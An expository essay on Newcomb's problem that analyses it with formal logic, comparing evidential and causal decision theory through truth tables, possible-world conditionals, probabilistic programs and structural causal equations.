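# Self-reference and formal models of predictor problems such as Newcomb's problem

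## Newcomb's problem and the logical terms needed to state it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. An agent faces two boxes, and a predictor has already decided what to put in one of them based on a forecast of which boxes the agent will take. Many later puzzles share this design, and all of them can be called "predictor problems". In each, the description of the situation refers to the choice that the agent is using the description to make. Such a circular description may fail to describe anything definite, and logicians have exact terms for the ways it can fail.

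### The problem and the two arguments about it

One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and that the predictor is very reliable, but does not know the forecast.

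| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, stated the problem in 1960 but never published it, according to Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010). Benford, who had worked with him, remembers that Newcomb would have taken just the one box because he saw no point in fighting "a God-like being". The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of the problem through a friend of both men, the Princeton mathematician Martin Kruskal, at a gathering that Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002) describes as a cocktail party. Nozick published the first paper on the problem in 1969. Martin Gardner gave it a column in *Scientific American* in July 1973, and the following year his *Reflections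 on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's reply to the readers' letters. Nozick closes a loophole there by specifying that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it forecasts that the agent will let some random event decide.

The argument for taking one box compares expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction is right, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. The expected payoff is then $1,000,000 × *p* for one-boxing and $1,000 × *p* + $1,001,000 × (1 − *p*) for two-boxing. If *p* is 0.9, these come to $900,000 and $101,000. They are equal when *p* is 0.5005, as many of Gardner's correspondents worked out, so the argument works even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*,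 uses this to describe versions of the problem that someone could stage today.

The argument for taking both boxes relies on dominance. An option dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. Two-boxing brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Nozick imagined that the far side of the box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week. He did not think this changed the decision significantly. Whatever the onlooker sees, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

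Two-boxers believe that the predictor has foreseen their choice and that they will leave with only $1,000, but they still think two-boxing is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists answer the complaint that one-boxers fare better by saying that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality.

Many letter writers objected that dominance reasoning is only safe when the states are independent of the act, and the contents of the box are not. One can also divide the possibilities into "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing, and neither dominates. Nozick had considered this response in his original paper and rejected it because of cases like that of a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them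 carried a dominant gene that causes an early and painful death and a tendency towards the scholarly life. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice has no effect on who the father is. He concluded that whether dominance reasoning applies depends on whether the act influences the state, not on whether it merely changes the probability we assign to the state. He admitted that a parallel case cannot settle the matter by itself, and that whoever offers one must also explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much less clear.

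Two theories of rational choice developed around the dispute. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, counting the act itself as evidence about the world. One-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, so an agent who follows EDT takes one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected payoff. Neither act changes what is in the box, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes.

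Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the quantity that EDT maximizes as E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average payoff *U* among the cases in which the agent in fact does *a*. For CDT it is E(*U*(*a*)), the average payoff if an outside intervention set the act to *a*. Suppose the agent gives probability *q* to the opaque box being full. An intervention on the act does not change *q*, so under CDT one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. Two-boxing therefore comes out $1,000 ahead regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

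Opinion remains split. Of the first 148 people who wrote to Gardner to try to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey reported in *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. The remaining 22 letters to Gardner are more relevant to the logic. Five people proposed some form of cheating, 13 believed the conditions to be impossible or inconsistent, and four maintained that the predictor cannot exist because assuming it does leads to a contradiction. To judge such objections, we need to know what makes a description contradictory.

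### Theory, model and fixed point

In logic, a theory is a set of sentences in a formal language. It need not explain anything. For example, a theory about whether Max and Agnes go to a party could contain only the sentence "Max goes if and only if Agnes goes". Each of them may go or stay home, so there are four possibilities. The sentence is true if both go or both stay home, and false in the other two cases.

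A model of a theory is an assignment of truth values that makes every sentence in the theory true. (For richer languages, whose sentences can be about numbers or other objects, a model is a structure containing such objects.) The theory about the party therefore has two models. If we add the sentence "Max goes", one model is left. If we instead add "Agnes goes exactly if Max stays at home", no model is left, because Agnes would have to do both the same as Max and the opposite.

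A theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. In the ordinary logic that most writers on predictor problems use, this means that the theory has at least one model. An inconsistent theory is useless as a description because, in this logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. An inconsistent theory of Newcomb's problem would therefore imply both "one-boxing is best" and "two-boxing is best".

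The same example illustrates a fixed point, which is a value *x* that a function *f* returns unchanged, so that *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose a neighbour guesses whether Max will go, infers from the guess what Agnes will do, and infers from that what Max will do. This procedure is a function from guesses about Max to conclusions about Max. If each sibling copies the other, the guess "he goes" leads back to "he goes", and "he stays" leads back to "he stays", so both guesses are fixed points. If Max copies Agnes while Agnes does the opposite of Max, each guess leads to the other and there is no fixed point. In this example, the fixed points correspond one-to-one with the models.

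A predictor may have to find a fixed point. If Max and Agnes hear the neighbour's guess and react to it, the guess comes true only if it is a fixed point of their reaction. The same holds for any forecast that the agent can see before choosing.

### The Liar and the Truth-teller

The best-known description that fails because of a loop is the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true, then what it says is correct, so it is false. If it is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true. Neither truth value is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains that calling the sentence neither true nor false does not solve the problem, because a similar contradiction arises for "This sentence is not true". If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it says, so it is true.

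The loop can run through more than one sentence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max says that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. Neither mentions their own claim, but the result is the same as with the Liar. The example has the same structure as the party with no model, with "true" in place of "goes".

The Truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true". If it is true, then things are as it says. If it is false, then its claim to be true is false, which is also consistent. Nothing in the sentence or the rest of the world determines which value is correct. With *L* for the Liar and *T* for the Truth-teller, the Liar requires *L* ↔ not-*L*, which has no model, while the Truth-teller requires *T* ↔ *T*, which any value satisfies.

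Logicians call the Liar itself a fixed point, meaning a fixed point among sentences, because it is equivalent to the claim that it is not true. Such a sentence exists in any language that can describe its own grammar and has a word for truth. But the Liar has no fixed point among truth values, because whichever value we assume it has, working through its meaning gives a different one.

A self-referring description can allow several answers, rule out every answer, or be harmless. For example, "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true. Some writers have argued that Newcomb's problem is a form of the Liar paradox, but self-reference alone would not be enough to show this.

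There is also no agreed test for whether a sentence refers to itself. Leitgeb (2002), in *What is a self-referential sentence?*, examined two definitions that philosophers had been using without stating them clearly. Under the first, a sentence is self-referential if it contains a term that names it, or if it generalizes over a class that includes it. This makes self-reference depend on wording, since a logically equivalent sentence may not meet the definition. Under the second, a sentence is circular if it is a fixed point of some operation on sentences. Virtually every sentence then qualifies, because one can invent a suitable operation for almost any sentence. It is better to ask what a predictor problem's description determines than whether the problem is self-referential.

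### Four tests for a well-posed problem

A predictor problem is well-posed if it passes four tests.

1. Every option has a model. For each thing the agent might do, the whole description can be true while the agent does it. A story with a predictor that never errs and a million already in the opaque box fails, because two-boxing would make the predictor wrong.
2. Each option fixes one outcome, or one probability distribution over outcomes. Where the agent observes something before acting, the test applies to policies, meaning rules that say what the agent does for each thing it might observe. A story fails if the only rule about the opaque box is that it holds the million exactly if an accurate note inside says so, because either choice is then compatible with a full box and with an empty one.
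3. The description says what stays fixed when we compare the options. A story fails if it gives only the predictor's past record and leaves open whether, had the agent chosen differently, the forecast would have been different or would have been wrong.
4. A best option exists. An agent who may name any whole number and receive that many dollars has no best choice, since a larger number is always available.

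The dominance argument about Newcomb's problem holds the contents of the box fixed while the choice varies, whereas the expected-payoff argument holds the predictor's accuracy fixed and lets the contents vary with the choice.

A problem can fail one of these tests without being contradictory. In the story with the infallible predictor and the full box, one-boxing has a model, so the story is consistent. It is defective only as a decision problem, because the agent cannot take one of the supposed options. The story of the accurate note has too many models, like the Truth-teller and unlike the Liar, which has none. The game of naming a number has a model and a definite payoff for every choice.

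George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, wrote to Gardner that the predictor would need to collect information faster than light. If he was right, no one could build such a predictor, but the theory describing it would still be consistent unless it included the laws of physics. Other correspondents held that nearly certain prediction of decisions is incompatible with free will, and so with making choices, while the problem assumes that the agent makes a genuine choice. They were claiming that the problem is inconsistent, but the contradiction follows only if one adds to the theory a sentence saying that no predictable act is a genuine choice. Nozick found their argument hard to assess because the predictor appears to predict the choices themselves.

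## The problem as a set of sentences, and the models that satisfy it

To check whether the basic story contradicts itself, we can write it as a theory and list its models. Suppose that the predictor never errs. Three sentence letters are enough:

- *A*: the agent takes only the opaque box. (If *A* is false, the agent takes both.)
- *P*: the predictor made the forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box.
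- *M*: the million is in the opaque box.

Maitzen and Wilson (2003) note in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that "has predicted" can be a success verb, meaning that whatever someone has predicted must occur. Here *P* means only that a forecast was made, which allows the forecast to be wrong unless a separate axiom makes it correct. This theory includes such an axiom.

The theory has two axioms, *P* ↔ *A* and *M* ↔ *P*, where ↔ means "if and only if". The first makes the forecast correct, and the second is the predictor's rule for filling the box. The first requires only that the forecast and the act agree, so a predictor that must *prove* what the agent will do needs different axioms.

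Three letters allow eight assignments of truth values. The payoff depends only on *A* and *M*.

| Row | *A* | *P* | *M* | *P* ↔ *A* | *M* ↔ *P* | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | holds | holds | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | true | true | false | holds | fails | $0 |
| 3 | true | false | true | fails | fails | $1,000,000 |
| 4 | true | false | false | fails | holds | $0 |
| 5 | false | true | true | fails | holds | $1,001,000 |
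| 6 | false | true | false | fails | fails | $1,000 |
| 7 | false | false | true | holds | fails | $1,001,000 |
| 8 | false | false | false | holds | holds | $1,000 |

Only rows 1 and 8 satisfy both axioms, so the theory is consistent and has two models. In one, the agent takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

### Why a choice needs two models

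Neither *A* nor its negation follows from the axioms, since each is false in one of the models. In *Newcomb's Problem and Backward Causality*, Suzuki (2000) treated the story of the perfect predictor as a system of axioms and concluded that the problem is "not logically decidable as a decision making proposition". This kind of undecidability is not a defect in the three-letter theory, because a description that settled the act would leave the agent nothing to decide. If we add the axiom "the agent takes both boxes", only row 8 is left, and there is no second case to compare with the $1,000.

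David Lewis made a similar point about probabilities in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). If an agent is already certain that he will not take one box, his decision problem breaks down because the probability of finding the million given that he takes one box is undefined. Calculating it means dividing by the probability that he takes one box, which is zero.

The short description has two models, so it leaves the agent's choice open. This does not imply that the agent's behaviour is random or uncaused. A longer theory that included the agent's brain and the laws of nature might have a single model, and the predictor might work from that theory.

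Some people will feel that this is too weak to count as a choice. *Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of free choice they might want. Under "independent free choice", the past is the same in all possible worlds and the decision does not depend on it. Under "contingent free choice", the prediction is correct in all possible worlds and the agent could have acted otherwise, meaning that in some possible world the agent does. Rows 1 and 8 together provide contingent free choice but not independent free choice. No other pair of rows could provide independent free choice without breaking an axiom, because if *P* stays the same while *A* varies, *P* ↔ *A* is false in one of the two rows.

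### What the two models leave out

A sentence in this language is true or false within one row, but choosing involves more than one row. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, hold that it is rational to ask, for each act under consideration, what would happen if one performed it. In row 1 the agent takes one box, and we cannot learn from the truth values in that row what would have happened if the agent had taken both. The "if ... then" of elementary logic does not help, because under it "if the agent takes both boxes, the million is there" is true in row 1 merely because the agent does not take both.

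The obvious remedy is to look at the other model too. Each act has exactly one model, so we can compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and recommend one box. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024) do this in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 as the prize. Their program draws a prediction and a choice at random, which gives four equally likely pairs. It then observes that the prediction equals the choice, which removes the two mismatched pairs. Finally, it splits into two branches, one that keeps only the two-boxing case and returns $1, and one that keeps only the one-boxing case and returns $10. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román compare the two results themselves, after both branches have ended.

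The axioms don't establish that this is the right comparison. Robert Heppe, one of Gardner's correspondents, wrote that the situation "is isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". He was right about the models. If *P* instead means that the predictor *watched* the agent take only the opaque box, and the predictor fills the box afterwards, the same two axioms hold and the same two rows remain. Nobody would defend taking both boxes in that game. Two-boxers care that the predictor acted before the agent did, but the three letters don't represent times or causes.

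### The rows behind the dominance argument

The dominance argument holds the forecast and the contents of the box fixed and varies the act. This means comparing row 1 with row 5 if the million is there, and row 8 with row 4 if the box is empty. But rows 4 and 5 both violate *P* ↔ *A*. The axioms imply that if the million is there, the agent takes only one box, so no model satisfies "two boxes and the million".

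Two-boxers have not necessarily made a logical mistake. Lewis, who was one, gave their reason as "If I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". He is in row 8, with $1,000. Row 4 is not what happened, but he claims it is what *would* have happened if he had left the thousand behind. On this view, *P* ↔ *A* means that forecast and act in fact agree, which does not limit what would have happened if he had acted differently. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper that opposes two-boxing, Gibbard and Harper keep to this reading even for a predictor they call "infallible", meaning one that in fact always predicts correctly.

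A list of truth values is not enough to express this reply. Fourny, drawing on Lewis's account of such conditionals, uses a set of possible worlds and a function that takes a world and a sentence and returns the closest world in which the sentence is true. "If *X* were so, *Y* would be so" holds in a world if *Y* is true in the world that the function returns for *X*. Let the worlds be the eight rows, and start in row 1. For "the agent takes both boxes", a one-boxer's function returns row 8 and a two-boxer's returns row 5. They can agree on every letter in row 1 and still disagree about the function, so the facts in row 1 do not determine which function is correct.

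If closeness is measured by counting changed letters, row 5 differs from row 1 in one letter and row 8 differs in all three, which favours the two-boxer. But if only rows that satisfy the axioms count as possible worlds, row 8 is the only candidate. Fourny regards this choice as an assumption about how the possible worlds are organized. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes a more definite rule, which judges an act by worlds that match the actual one in every fact that the decision does not causally affect. The decision does not causally affect the forecast or the contents of the box, so the rule selects rows 4 and 5. Applying it also requires us to say which facts the decision affects, and the original theory does not specify them.

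Access to these rows may not be enough to justify two-boxing by dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle that the standard argument relies on and offer a different argument for two-boxing.

*Two-boxing is irrational* accepts the two-boxer's reading of the conditional but argues against using it as a reason to act. It holds that an aim which can only be stated with "would" justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it yields an ordinary aim, one that can be stated without "would". For example, a businessman wants only to do better than his rival would have done in his place, and he believes that the rival would have made a million dollars. This gives him the ordinary aim of making more than a million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000 but does not help him choose between deals worth two million and three million.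 Similarly, someone who has decided to take both boxes, and therefore believes that the opaque box is empty, wants to get more than she would by taking one box. She believes that she would get nothing that way, so her ordinary aim is to get more than nothing. But she cannot deny that she will also achieve this aim if she takes one box, since all her evidence indicates that one-boxers get a million.

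The argument depends on its principle, which a two-boxer can reject. As the paper acknowledges, she can say that she cares only about getting more than she otherwise would. The principle requires a reason that can be checked within one row of the table, but her reason compares two rows. Any choice involves some kind of comparison, so I doubt that she has to accept that restriction.

### A rule about models

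The theory does not yet include the assumption that the agent wants money. Suppose we try to add "the agent takes the better-paid act". To check whether this is true in row 8, we have to know what the agent gets in the other models. The statement is therefore about the whole set of models, and no sentence built from *A*, *P* and *M* can express it.

To see why, take row 8 again, where the agent gets $1,000. In the original theory the other model pays $1,000,000, so the rule removes row 8. Now take a theory with the axioms "not-*P*" and "not-*M*", in which the predictor has forecast two-boxing and the box is empty, but the forecast may be wrong. Its models are rows 4 and 8, and the rule keeps row 8 because the agent gets nothing in row 4. But any sentence in the three letters has the same truth value in row 8 whichever theory we add it to, so it can't remove the row from the first theory and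 keep it in the second.

Adding *A* to the original theory would leave only row 1. But *A* only means that the agent takes one box, and we would have to compare the payoffs first to know that we should add it. The rule has to come from outside the theory. If we impose it on the original theory's two models, only the one in which the agent receives $1,000,000 remains.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) bases a solution for games on a procedure of this kind. The players are rational and predict one another correctly in all possible worlds. The procedure repeatedly removes outcomes that give some player less than that player could have secured, until one outcome is left or, in some games, none. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each can secure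 1 by defecting, so the procedure first removes the outcomes that give someone 0. In the two that remain, the players act alike, so cooperating now secures 2, and the procedure removes mutual defection too, leaving mutual cooperation.

A story can also become contradictory if it refers to a rule of choice. Lewis imagined a predictor who leaves the million only if he foresees that the agent will make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is evidence of the million, so EDT recommends it. If it is two-boxing, EDT recommends two-boxing for the same reason. If the two are tied, the predictor never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and they are not tied. All three cases are contradictory, so the story is impossible. Two-boxers explain their smaller winnings by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Lewis regretfully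 conceded that a follower of EDT can consistently deny that any predictor could reward what EDT counts as irrational, except by surprise.

Someone suggested to Lewis that the story becomes possible if the agent is certain from the start that she will do the rational thing. He answered that such an agent is no longer deliberating. Maitzen and Wilson turn a related difficulty into an objection to Newcomb's problem. They argue that a rational agent gives one-boxing a probability of zero unless she accepts that it makes the million likely. But she can accept this only if the probability of the million given one-boxing is defined, and it is defined only if one-boxing already has a probability above zero. They conclude that these conditions presuppose one another endlessly and that the problem is ill-formed.

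The regress does not arise in the three-letter theory, because both models exist before anyone applies the rule. We compare them and then remove one. The objection does have force against descriptions in which the agent takes her own rationality as a premise before she compares the models.

### A predictor that can err

If the predictor is very reliable but not perfect, *P* ↔ *A* may be false, so we have to drop it. *M* ↔ *P* still holds, so the models are now rows 1, 4, 5 and 8, the same rows that the dominance argument uses. Each act has two models, and so two possible payoffs. "The forecast is right 99% of the time" cannot replace *P* ↔ *A* as an axiom, because it is not true or false in any single row. We need a probability measure, which here assigns each row a number, with the four numbers adding up to 1.

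The number of models jumps from two to four when the predictor becomes fallible, but the expected payoffs change smoothly. If the predictor is right 99.9% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $999,000 and two-boxing of $2,000, close to the $1,000,000 and $1,000 of the perfect case. It is therefore awkward to argue for one-boxing solely on the grounds that rows 4 and 5 are impossible, since that argument fails if the predictor is even slightly fallible. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* goes further and argues that it is irrational to think it matters whether the predictor is infallible, in the sense of being certainly actually correct, and attributes the contrary intuition to a well-documented cognitive illusion.

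Di Lavore and colleagues also analyze a version in which the predictor is right 80% of the time. They assume even odds for the prediction, which the story does not specify. All four pairs of prediction and choice are now possible. After rescaling, each matching pair has probability 2/5 and each mismatched pair has 1/10. Among the cases where the agent takes both boxes, the payoff is $11 with probability 1/5 and $1 with probability 4/5, an average of $3. Among the cases where the agent takes one box, the payoff is $10 with probability 4/5 and otherwise nothing, an average of $8.

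Di Lavore and colleagues therefore still favour one box, but this does not follow from the measure alone. Under the same four probabilities, the opaque box is full half the time. If we hold that probability fixed while varying the act, as causal decision theory does, one-boxing has an expected value of $5 and two-boxing $6.

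## Ways to write "if I take one box"

The two calculations above use the same four probabilities, but taking one box comes out $5 ahead in one and taking both comes out $1 ahead in the other. The results differ because the phrase "if I take one box" means something different in each, and there are at least five formal ways to write such a phrase. The differences show up in the sentence "If I took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty", which one-boxers rely on and two-boxers deny whenever the box contains the million.

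As before, *A* means that the agent takes only the opaque box and *M* means that the million is in it, so the sentence has the form "if not-*A*, then not-*M*". In the relevant rows of the earlier table, an agent who takes one box finds the million (row 1) or nothing (row 4), and an agent who takes both finds the million (row 5) or an empty opaque box (row 8).

### The material conditional

Elementary logic treats "if not-*A*, then not-*M*" as the material conditional "*A* or not-*M*", which is false only if the agent takes both boxes and the million is there. The test sentence is therefore true in rows 1, 4 and 8 and false in row 5.

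In row 1, any material conditional about taking both boxes is true because the agent takes only one. That includes "if I take both boxes, I will receive a billion dollars". In row 8, the agent takes both boxes, so every conditional about taking one box is true. Once the act is settled, these conditionals cannot help the agent compare it with the alternative, because they are true whatever payoff they name. For example, an agent that has settled on both boxes can truly say that one-boxing pays nothing. Such conditionals are spurious, and they can mislead an agent that chooses by proving statements about its own choice.

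An agent who is still undecided might instead weight the outcomes by the probabilities of these conditionals. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will take one box, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever act she chooses. Then "If I take both boxes, the opaque box is empty" has probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999, and "If I take both boxes, the opaque box is full" has probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901. The box cannot be both full and empty, so the two weights should add up to 1. They add up to 1.9 because each includes the 0.9 probability that she takes only one box.

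### Truth in every model

On a stricter reading, a conditional is true only if the material conditional holds in every model of the theory. With a perfect predictor, the test sentence holds in both models, rows 1 and 8, so it is true. "If I took both boxes, the opaque box would be full" fails in row 8, so it is false. This reading therefore leads to the earlier comparison of the two models, which favours taking one box.

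If the agent adds her decision to the theory before she finishes comparing the acts, no model of the theory includes the other act, so every conditional with that act as its antecedent is vacuously true again.

The reading also fails if the predictor can err. The models are then rows 1, 4, 5 and 8. The test sentence is false in row 5, and its opposite, that the box would be full, is false in row 8. The theory implies only that each act has one of two payoffs, whether the predictor errs once in ten games or once in a billion.

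### Conditional probability

We can also ask how probable it is that the box is empty, given that the agent takes both boxes:

P(not-*M* | not-*A*) = P(not-*M* and not-*A*) / P(not-*A*)

With the 99% predictor, the probability that the box is empty given two-boxing is 0.99, and the probability that it is full given two-boxing is 0.01. The two add up to 1 as long as the agent has some chance of taking both boxes, however small. Dividing by P(not-*A*) discards the one-boxing cases, which had made both material conditionals look probable.

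Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses these weights. For a 99% predictor, Kment calculates expected payoffs of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. On this reading, the test sentence has a degree of support rather than a truth value. A two-boxer can accept that the degree is 0.99 but deny that it gives her a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

The programming language of Di Lavore and colleagues has this reading built in. Their program for the perfect predictor, which puts $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one, runs as follows for an agent who takes both boxes:

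```
1  prediction ← uniform {one, both}
2  choice     ← uniform {one, both}
3  observe (prediction = choice)
4  outcome    ← payoff for (prediction, choice)
5  observe (choice = both)
6  return (outcome)
```

Each of the four pairs of prediction and choice starts with a weight of 1/4. An "observe" line deletes the pairs that fail its condition and leaves the other weights unchanged. After line 5, one pair remains, with weight 1/4 and a payoff of $1. Dividing by the total remaining weight gives this pair probability 1, so the payoff is certain to be $1.

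The same instruction expresses the predictor's accuracy in line 3 and the agent's act in line 5, so both enter the calculation as information that someone has learned. The language also lets two lines change places if neither uses the other's result. Lines 1 and 2 meet this condition, so a program in which the agent chooses before the predictor forecasts counts as the same program. A two-boxer will object that this leaves out the most important fact in the story. Di Lavore and colleagues write that a naive formalization which ignores statistical correlations is generally accepted to give a wrong answer. Causal decision theorists do not accept this, because they deliberately disregard the correlation between act and forecast.

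### The closest world

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the closest-world reading of sentences with "would". I write *X* > *Y* for "if *X* were so, *Y* would be so". Stalnaker's version always picks a single closest world, like the function that Fourny uses. Lewis's version allows for ties. In his version, *X* > *Y* is true if some sphere of worlds around the actual one contains at least one *X*-world and the material conditional from *X* to *Y* is true at every world in that sphere. It is also trivially true if no *X*-world is accessible. The material conditional is harmless here because the sphere must include a world in which the agent performs the other act.

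Gibbard and Harper built a version of causal decision theory (CDT) on such sentences. As Dorst (2013) explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, their formula for the value of an act *X* is

U(*X*) = Σ P(*X* > *S*) × D(*S*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *S*, and D(*S*) is how desirable each one is. EDT has P(*S* | *X*) in place of P(*X* > *S*).

Gibbard and Harper count a state as causally independent of a choice between two acts if it would hold after either act or after neither. They take the million to be independent in this sense. If desirability is the payoff in dollars, their formula then gives two-boxing the same $1,000 lead as the earlier calculation for CDT. On this view, the test sentence is true if the opaque box is empty and false if it is full.

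All of this depends on which world is closest. For an agent in row 1, the test sentence is false if row 5, where the contents of the box are the same, is closer, and true if row 8, where the predictor is still right, is closer. The story doesn't determine which of the two is closer.

According to Kment, causal decision theorists who use these conditionals commonly want the closest world to share the actual past up to the time of the act and to obey the actual laws of nature. If the laws are deterministic, no world in which the agent acts differently can do both. Lewis gave priority to the past, so his closest world matches ours until the act or shortly before it, when a small violation of the laws, a "miracle", changes what the agent does. The box was filled long before that, so its contents stay the same. Other philosophers keep the laws and let the past differ, perhaps only slightly. If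 the laws guarantee that the forecast is right, the forecast must differ too.

Dorst argues that Gibbard and Harper's own formula favours one-boxing. The agent is confident that the predictor is right, and Dorst thinks she could hardly be so confident if she believed that it errs in a large share of nearby worlds, since for all she knows she is in one of them. So we should assume that the predictor is right in nearby worlds too. If it is right in all of them, the opaque box would be full if she took one box and empty if she took both. The formula then gives $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

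This argument has a gap because the formula depends only on the closest world for each act. A predictor could be right in almost all nearby worlds and still be wrong in the closest one where the agent acts differently. A two-boxer will say that this is what happens, because the closest such world has a different act but the same past. The worlds that the agent may be in, for all she knows, need not include the world that would result if she acted differently.

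Dorst also attacks the definition of causal independence with an example. Suppose that today is my only chance ever to visit the zoo. If I went, it would have been true a year ago that I was one year away from going, and if I stayed at home it would not. The past fact varies with my choice, but I do not cause it. The example shows that the definition confuses two kinds of dependence. But it does not show that the million varies with the choice in the same noncausal way, because the fact about the zoo is partly about today and the fact that there are banknotes in a box is not.

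In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), Gaifman supposes that Eve has taken one box and the money is there. He asks whether a world where she takes both and the money is still there is closer than one where she takes both and it is missing, and answers that "the only way to decide this is by invoking causality". If we thought that taking both boxes causes the money to be missing, we would presumably count the second world as closer. Gaifman, who favours taking one box, concludes that talk of possible worlds formalizes the causal intuition and adds no further motive for taking both.

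I think this is right about the standard defence of two-boxing. It does not weaken the position of someone who already believes that only causal consequences matter, but she cannot offer the closest-world analysis as independent support for that position. I am less sure that causality is the only possible basis for ranking worlds, because some one-boxers use a different one.

### Choices that would also have been foreseen

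Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, distinguish causal dependence from counterfactual dependence. In their example, the results of measuring two entangled photons depend on each other counterfactually, although neither measurement causes the other's result. They argue that a player can similarly believe that the forecast would have been different if she had chosen differently, without believing that she can affect the past. Two-boxers assume that the forecast would have stayed the same, while one-boxers assume that the predictor would have foreseen the other choice too. Fourny and colleagues regard both groups as rational.

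Fourny later put the two assumptions into formulas. In CDT, the forecast does not vary with the choice, so

P(one box > full) = P(both boxes > full) = P(full).

In the alternative, which Fourny names "Non-Nashian Decision Theory" because the game theorist John Nash's equilibrium holds the other players' choices fixed,

P(one box > full) = P(both boxes > empty) = 1.

One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, and the test sentence is true whatever the box contains.

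With a perfect predictor, EDT gives the same two amounts. Fourny insists that the theories are distinct because a conditional probability expresses a correlation, which is always symmetric, whereas a counterfactual can hold in one direction only. The paper with Reiche and Dupuy blurs this difference by equating counterfactual dependence with statistical dependence and calling it symmetrical. Conditional probabilities and counterfactuals still clearly differ once the agent is certain that she has taken one box. A probability conditional on her having taken both is then undefined, but "if I had taken both boxes, the box would have been empty" can still be true.

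The assumption about foresight needs support. Fourny's version of the story mentions thousands of past predictions, all of them correct. That record covers only the choices people made, so it does not establish what the predictor would have forecast if they had chosen differently.

### Setting the act by hand

A structural equation states what causally determines a variable. Sjölander describes Newcomb's problem with six of them. I have changed some of the letters to avoid a clash with *A* and *M*:

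```
G := g(e1)             background facts about the agent
D := d(G, e2)          the decision theory the agent follows
B := b(G, D, e3)       the agent's beliefs about the situation
F := f(G, D, e4)       forecast: 1 for both boxes, 0 for one
T := t(D, B, G, e5)    act: 1 for both boxes, 0 for one
U := xT + z(1 − F)     payoff
```

Here *x* is the $1,000 and *z* is the $1,000,000. The sign := means that the quantities on the right cause the one on the left, so the equations cannot be rearranged like ordinary ones. The terms *e1* to *e5* stand for all other influences, and each agent is a particular set of values for them.

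To evaluate "if I took both boxes", we delete the equation for *T* and write 1 wherever *T* appears. The payoff becomes *x* + *z*(1 − *F*). For one box we write 0 instead and get *z*(1 − *F*). The equation for *F* does not contain *T*, so the forecast is the same in both cases and two-boxing pays *x* more for every agent. The test sentence is true if the forecast was two-boxing, and false otherwise. The closest-world reading that keeps the contents of the box gives the same verdict. The equations in effect supply the missing ranking of worlds by holding fixed everything that the act does not causally affect.

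The verdict depends on leaving *T* out of the equation for *F*. Sjölander justifies this by saying that it is logically impossible for the act to affect an earlier forecast. The weaker claim that the story contains no backward causation is enough.

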